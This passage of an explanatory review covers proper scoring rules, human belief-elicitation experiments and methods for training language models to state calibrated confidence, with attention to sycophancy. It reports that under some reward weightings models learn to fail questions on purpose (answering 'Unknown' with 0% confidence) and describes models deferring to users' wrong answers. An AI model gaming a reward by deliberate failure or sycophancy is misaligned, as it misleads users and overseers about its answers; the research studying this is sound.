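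Adding one point for a right answer gives A an advantage of 0.4 points, so agreement would have to add more than 0.4 points to change the choice. The extra point doesn't distort the confidence, because it doesn't depend on the number reported. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rewards this way when training models. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some other combinations let a model score higher by making deliberate mistakes.

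Asking a model for its confidence provides no payoff, even if the prompt says "your confidence will be graded with the Brier score". In an ordinary chat nobody calculates the score, and the model's parameters stay the same whatever number it gives. The line may still change the number, because models learn from their training how people write when someone is grading their forecasts. A payoff in training does change the parameters, because developers adjust the model towards high-scoring replies whether or not the prompt mentions a score.

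The penalties that Wang and colleagues described to their models were instructions in this sense. They had little effect on the models' behavior, but that doesn't show how the same models would behave after training that deducted points for mistakes.

### What people do when they know the payoff

Economists pay people for accurate forecasts in experiments, so they have had to check whether proper scoring rules work in practice. One known problem is that when the Brier score determines how much money people receive, a cautious person may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe. This avoids a very low payment, even though reporting their true belief would earn more on average.

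One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, a person who reports a probability *q* that an event will happen wins the prize with probability

$$1-(1-q)^2 \text{ if it happens,} \qquad 1-q^2 \text{ if it doesn't}$$

Under the binarized scoring rule, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report their beliefs honestly, however cautious they are about money. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) found that people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule, the version of the Brier score that pays in money.

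*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people report more truthfully when they know exactly how the rule pays. Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight in ten. They then reported how likely they thought the red urn was, with an eight-dollar prize at stake. Because the students already knew the chance, the researchers counted any other number as a false report.

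About 60 students took part in each version, over ten rounds. All of them read that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning, but what else they learned about the payment depended on the version.

| What students learned beyond "honesty is best" | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of these rounds, reports shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
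| A description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The exact chances and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |

Showing students the exact incentives almost doubled the rate of false reports. On average, those reports missed the true chance by 17 points.

The payments help to explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who reports it honestly wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. A student who reports 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. The lower report reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning when the urn is blue by 15 points. One participant explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had selected, which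 is true but nine points below the overall chance with an honest report.

Two further tests support this explanation. In one, students received no exact figures at the start, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their report had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the other, 162 people chose among the pairs of winning chances without making a forecast. Most did not choose the best pair, and the most common mistake was choosing one that was too balanced.

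The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 participants. When participants weren't given the exact payment figures, men put their chance of winning a tournament 15 points higher than women of similar performance did. When participants were given the figures, the gap was 4 points and was not statistically significant.

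*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the shift towards 50%. It reuses the original data, so it supports the analysis but doesn't show that the result would hold with other people. But Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern under the quadratic rule. When the true chance wasn't 50%, false reports were more common with the payment figures (39.2%) than without them (25.6%).

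Payment may still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reported more accurately with incentives than without them. Their own main experiment didn't test this, because every version offered the same prize and varied only what people knew about it. Their result shows that a scoring rule can be proper in theory and still encourage people to misreport once they see how it works.

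Cautious people also distort their reports when they have money riding on the event, as *Eliciting beliefs* (2013) describes using theory and experiment. Someone who has bet on a football team could report a lower chance that it will win, because the scoring rule would then pay more if the team lost, even though the bet itself doesn't depend on the report. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that a forecaster who gives some outcomes more weight than their probability justifies will report those weights instead of the belief. For such reasons, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) treat the use of incentives as a trade-off in *A penny for your thoughts*, a survey of these methods.

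### Whether rating confidence changes what people do

Asking people how sure they are can also change their answers. Psychologists call this reactivity and have tested it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern and the problems get progressively harder.

In 2017, Birney, Beckmann and colleagues reported results from 252 managers who took the test with or without rating their confidence. The managers who gave ratings did worse, particularly on the difficult problems, and the size of the effect varied with their personality. However, two of the same researchers later found that university students who rated their confidence did better than a control group.

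A further experiment suggested why the results might differ. Rating their confidence improved the performance of people who had been confident in their reasoning before the test and harmed that of people who had not, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. They proposed that a request for confidence makes people think about how good they are at the task, which encourages those who already trust their ability and discourages those who don't.

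Similarly, asking for confidence made some of the language models that Huang and colleagues tested easier to persuade and others harder. The cause is probably different, though. A person who has rated ten answers expects to rate the eleventh and may approach it differently, which can't happen with a model that gets each question in a new conversation.

The managers and students also had no one arguing with them. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker studied resistance to persuasion in experiments published in 2007. As Huang and colleagues recount, the psychologists distinguished two kinds of certainty about an attitude. Clarity is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness is the sense that the attitude is valid. Each independently predicted how well people resisted persuasion.

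This distinction is useful because a confidence question concerns only correctness. People who are often asked for an opinion might become clearer about what they think without finding any new reason to believe it. If so, repeated questions could make them more stubborn whether or not they were right, and would be a poor remedy for agreement bias even in people.

A model also probably lacks anything like clarity about its own attitudes. When it repeats "confidence: 4 out of 5", it adds a line of text to the conversation, which may or may not make it more likely to keep its answer. The mixed results in models therefore do not contradict the human research, which concerned people's sense of their own attitudes.

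### Questions with no answer to check

The Brier and logarithmic scores need an outcome, so they can't be applied to personal choices such as whether to repaint the kitchen. In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a method for such questions called the Bayesian truth serum.

Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

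$$\text{score for answer } k = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving } k}{\text{average predicted share for } k}$$

If 40% of people say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is 25%, everyone who says yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions using a version of the logarithmic rule.

The method works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose 70% of viewers like a film if it is popular and 30% like it if it is unpopular, and both cases are equally likely beforehand. A viewer who liked the film should think there is a 70% chance that it is popular and predict that 58% of viewers liked it. A viewer who disliked it should predict 42%.

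If the film is popular, 70% of viewers say they like it. The average prediction is only about 53%, because the viewers who disliked it pull it down. Saying "I liked it" then earns 0.28 and saying "I disliked it" earns −0.43. If the film is unpopular, the two scores swap. A viewer who liked the film, and so puts a 70% chance on its being popular, expects the following:

| What the viewer says | Expected score for the answer |
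|---|---|
| "I liked it" (honest) | 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.07 |
| "I disliked it" (dishonest) | −0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.28 = −0.22 |

Viewers score higher by answering honestly, even though nobody can check whether they enjoyed the film. This also holds for viewers who expect to be in the minority, which would not be the case if the rule simply rewarded matching the majority.

This result depends on strong assumptions. There must be many respondents, they must start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and they must update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Two respondents must draw the same conclusion about everyone else if and only if they hold the same opinion. Under these assumptions, honesty is the best response for anyone who expects the others to be honest, but it isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will say yes, each answer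 scores ln(1) = 0, so the rule doesn't penalize them for agreeing.

That weakness matters for language models because 100 replies from one model are not 100 separate opinions. The same training produced them all. If the prompt contained a user's view, the model could lean towards it in every reply and correctly predict that its other replies would too. Different models might be better respondents, though they learn from much of the same text and often from similar human ratings. Even with ideal respondents, the method would reward sincerity rather than wisdom, so it could at best show that a model's advice was sincere.

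### What carries over to language models

A second reward can distort the reports of anything that adjusts them to increase its total reward, including a model in training. If developers reward stated confidence without checking it against the facts, they should expect the model to state whatever number raters like. Adding a proper scoring rule helps only to the extent that it outweighs the reward for pleasing people. Removing that reward is safer, for example by hiding the user's opinion from whoever grades the confidence.

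A user can't change how a model was trained, but can do something similar by asking a neutral question in a new conversation. That doesn't remove any general habit the model may have of giving high confidence numbers.

The Pittsburgh experiment is a reason to doubt that a detailed scoring formula in a prompt would work better than a plain request for an honest estimate. But the students' bias probably doesn't apply to models. The students moved towards 50% to protect their chance of winning a prize, and a model in a chat has no prize to win. Tuned models usually err away from 50%. Anyone who wants to use a formula should therefore test it against a plain request on questions with known answers, since we can't tell from the human results which way it would push a model's estimates.

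More fundamentally, every proof above assumes that the forecaster actually holds a probability *p*, which may not be true of a language model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the same answer depends on whose turn it appears in, and Tran found that several measures of confidence moved in different directions within one conversation. If a model has no single estimate that stays the same while someone asks about it, an honest report may have nothing to match.

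A scoring rule can still be useful in that case. The formula for the expected Brier penalty also holds if *p* is the share of similar questions that the model gets right, whatever the model believes. Training on the score would then push the stated number towards that share. Users would get the well-calibrated number they need, but it would not be evidence that the model had reported a belief.

People may not hold exact probabilities either. Savage observed that people find it hard to work out even their own probabilities, and that those who practised with scoring rules felt it made them less vague. Danz and colleagues question whether their participants held exact probabilities, and suggest asking simpler questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether its chance is above some cut-off. This advice suits language models, whose percentages tend to bunch at a few values. A user who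 would check any answer with less than a 70% chance of being right could ask the model whether the chance is above 70%, though that answer could be sycophantic too.

The urn experiment could also be run on models, and would avoid much of the uncertainty about what they believe. A researcher would tell a model the chance that the urn is red, say 80%, and ask it to report that chance. In some conversations, the user would add that they feel sure the urn is blue but have seen no evidence. The right report is always 80%, so any difference between conversations would come from the user's opinion rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. However, a model might pass this test by copying the number from the prompt and still defer to users on real questions, where it has to supply the number itself.

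## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A scoring rule becomes a real incentive when developers include it in a model's training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If wrong answers given with 95% confidence score badly, the model becomes less likely to state 95% in similar cases.

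The usual training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

### A reward for both the answer and the confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses how uncertain it is and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

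$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The table shows what different confidence figures earn, first for single answers and then on average.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both of the last two columns, the honest figure earns the most. The reason is clear from the average reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right. Subtracting the expected Brier penalty from *p* gives

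$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² penalizes misstated confidence, and *p*² rewards choosing a better answer, which the Brier penalty alone does not do.

### When a deliberate mistake earns more

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the reward above, this earns exactly 0, while an honest attempt earns *p*², which is never less. Even a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.04. The weights matter, though. If developers count the Brier penalty twice, an honest attempt earns

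$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below one half, so the model would do better to fail such questions on purpose. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

Tan and colleagues showed that models learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different rewards on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

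| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave up mostly on the harder questions, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Those replies would get a perfect score if judged on calibration alone.

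Models don't always learn to fail on purpose. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems, including hard ones that the model got right only about a third of the time, but it cut accuracy to almost zero on another set. A reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence gives models no reason, in theory, to fail on purpose. Even so, accuracy on easy problems in the second set was 33% with that reward, compared with 53% when the reward depended only on correctness.

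### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the training would include questions that warranted low confidence. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not trained on, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

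| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New tasks accuracy | New tasks ECE | New tasks AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the combined reward almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Much of that improvement in calibration came from getting the overall level of confidence right. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and it would have scored about 0.24 by stating 62% every time. An AUROC of 0.69 is useful, but the model still gave many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

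The benefit only partly carried over to new tasks, where stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Training on right answers alone, however, had made calibration worse than in the base model. A version trained on maths problems showed a similar pattern. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for training on right answers alone.

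Damani and colleagues also tested the effects of training and prompting separately, and found that rewarding accurate confidence improved calibration far more than asking the model to think carefully about its uncertainty. When they told the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of only 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

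The trained model's confidence figures were also more consistent with one another. When it gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 100%, as it should. On new tasks, the total was still above 100%, but closer to it than after training on right answers alone.

### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to leave the answer out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer a question, treated that answer as fixed, and then had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. They rewarded only the rating. Since the model could not gain by changing its answer, they could safely use the logarithmic score. They moved ratings of 0 and 10 slightly inward to avoid infinite penalties.

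On trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe trained on the model's activations was about as well calibrated on these questions, with an ECE of 0.019.

Results on new subjects were mixed. On medical exam questions, training lowered ECE from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, though AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. The probe's ECE on the common-sense questions was 0.48, much worse than the trained model's. Training a model to state its confidence therefore seems to carry over to new subjects better than probing its activations does, but not reliably enough to skip testing on each new subject.

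Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, found a cheaper method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Just before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number it might write. ConfTuner reads the probability *P(i)* of each whole percentage *i* from 0 to 100 and calculates the Brier penalty that the model would incur on average:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} P(i)\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

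Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 50%. The loss is then the average of 0.81 (0.9²) and 0.25 (0.5²), or 0.53. Training reduces this loss by making lower percentages more likely. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to its actual chance of being right.

Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows ECE before and after training. The last column is an average over four sets of questions not used in training.

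| Model | HotpotQA (used in training) | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |

The trained Llama also rated GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own (average ECE of 0.097 versus 0.164). This could help reduce agreement bias, since a separate model can rate an answer without seeing what the user said. However, Li and colleagues didn't test that use, and they leave open how far their method extends to complex conversations.

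### Numbers that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating low confidence only if the model sometimes does so. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, before calibration training, three recent open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Even when their answers were wrong, the models mostly stated one of a few high numbers.

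The paper analyses a simplified case in which a model chooses from a fixed list of confidence values. If it chooses value *i* with probability *π<sub>i</sub>*, the strength of the training's push towards that value is

$$\pi_i \times (\text{average reward for value } i - \text{average reward overall})$$

Suppose the right confidence is 30%, but the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. Training then pushes it towards 30% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two figures equally often. ConfTuner's loss also weights each number by its probability, so it should have the same weakness, which might help explain ConfTuner's poor result with Qwen.

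The researchers saw this effect when they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model kept giving the same few high confidence values. Its average confidence differed by only 9.7% between two sets of maths problems, although its accuracy differed by 39.1%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to use the whole confidence scale by imitating examples. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers receive a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. They then balance the examples so that every target appears equally often. The model learns what confidence to state from all the answers, but learns the reasoning only from the right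 ones.

Reinforcement learning follows as before. The table compares the main methods on the same model, with results averaged over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of questions on other subjects.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other subjects ECE | Other subjects AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
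| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* after CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* after CalibSFT | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 |

CalibSFT improved both methods and slightly raised accuracy. Neither method was clearly better overall, and even the best ECE on other subjects was 0.18.

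The Brier penalty may also be replaceable. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage, roughly the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its errors within a set limit. With those rewards, removing the Brier penalty made little difference or helped.

These methods clearly improve the calibration of stated confidence on plain questions, at least in models with up to 9 billion parameters. There is much less evidence on whether they reduce agreement with users.

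### Does training for agreement ruin calibration?

If agreement and poor calibration had the same cause, training a model to agree should make its calibration worse. Sahoo (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. During training, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 points for hedging. It could earn up to 0.5 points more for confident language. Sahoo then measured the model's calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using the token probabilities of the options.

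Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 in the original model and 0.103 after it was trained to agree, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A version trained on ordinary trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. When Sahoo corrected all three models' probabilities using questions with known answers, the model trained to agree had a lower ECE than the original (0.042 compared with 0.060).

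This doesn't show that agreement leaves calibration intact. The training may have been too weak to make the model agreeable. Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample prompts before the training, and Sahoo's main results don't include how often it agreed afterwards. The margins of error were also too wide to reveal a moderate change in ECE.

The test questions contained no user opinions either, so a model could have learned to agree with every user and still have had the same ECE on them. Good calibration on neutral questions is therefore poor evidence that a model resists pressure to agree.

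### Calibration-trained models under pressure

The main experiments on these training methods all use questions that don't include a user's opinion. Searches of recent preprints found no test of a calibration-trained model under user pressure, though one may exist.

There is good reason to doubt that the calibration would carry over to conversations in which users push wrong answers. Suppose a trained model states 80% confidence on every question and gets 80 of 100 right. Users then push wrong answers, and the model gives up 24 of its right answers, leaving 56. If it still states 80%, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.24. Training would not have discouraged this, because it never penalized the model for stating high confidence in an answer it took from a user.

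Even a change of subject undid much of the improvement in the experiments above. A user's opinion is more harmful because it makes particular wrong answers more likely and can supply arguments for them, which the model may repeat when it analyses its own uncertainty. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that persuasion over several turns worsened calibration in the models they tested, so they trained a correction for it.

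If the training questions included user opinions, the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* would discourage unjustified agreement. Replacing an answer that has a 70% chance of being right with a user's answer that has a 30% chance would lower the average reward from 0.7² = 0.49 to 0.3² = 0.09. By design, the reward in *Rewarding Doubt* would not have this effect. It could at most teach the model to state low confidence after giving in to the user.

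The result would depend on how often the users in training are right. If they are right 90% of the time, a model can earn 0.81 per question by repeating whatever they say and stating 90% confidence. It would be well calibrated in training but completely sycophantic, and its confidence would be too high for users who are wrong more often. If the training users are always wrong, the model may learn to reject every suggestion, including correct ones. A sensible mixture would include both reliable and unreliable users, with some sign in the text of how reliable each one is.

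In the closest experiment, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, every training prompt included a user's opinion. A 3-billion-parameter model answered true/false questions and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". Its reward was the Bayesian truth serum score, calculated across 64 attempts at each question, so the training needed no answer key. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

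A plain reward for right answers worked about as well as the truth serum. Rewarding only the predicted percentage, using a version of the logarithmic rule, also reduced the number of changed answers, though by less. This suggests that scoring a number can affect the answer given with it. But the model was predicting other people's answers, not stating its confidence in its own, so the result may not apply to confidence training.

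*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training aimed more directly at agreement bias. It pairs questions that contain pressure with versions that don't, and gives separate rewards for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided and answering correctly, among other things. This reduced the bias in five models. It also helped by up to 17 points against a kind of pressure that was not part of the training. Nobody seems to have shown that training on neutral questions carries over to new forms of pressure in this way.

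The missing test would take fairly little work because Damani and colleagues have released their models. A researcher could compare the model trained on right answers alone with the one trained on the combined reward, asking both the same questions with no user opinion, a wrong one and a right one. If the second model abandoned as many right answers as the first but stated much lower confidence in the wrong ones it adopted, the training would have produced a useful warning without reducing agreement. If its confidence stayed high, the calibration would have failed in the conversations where users most need it.
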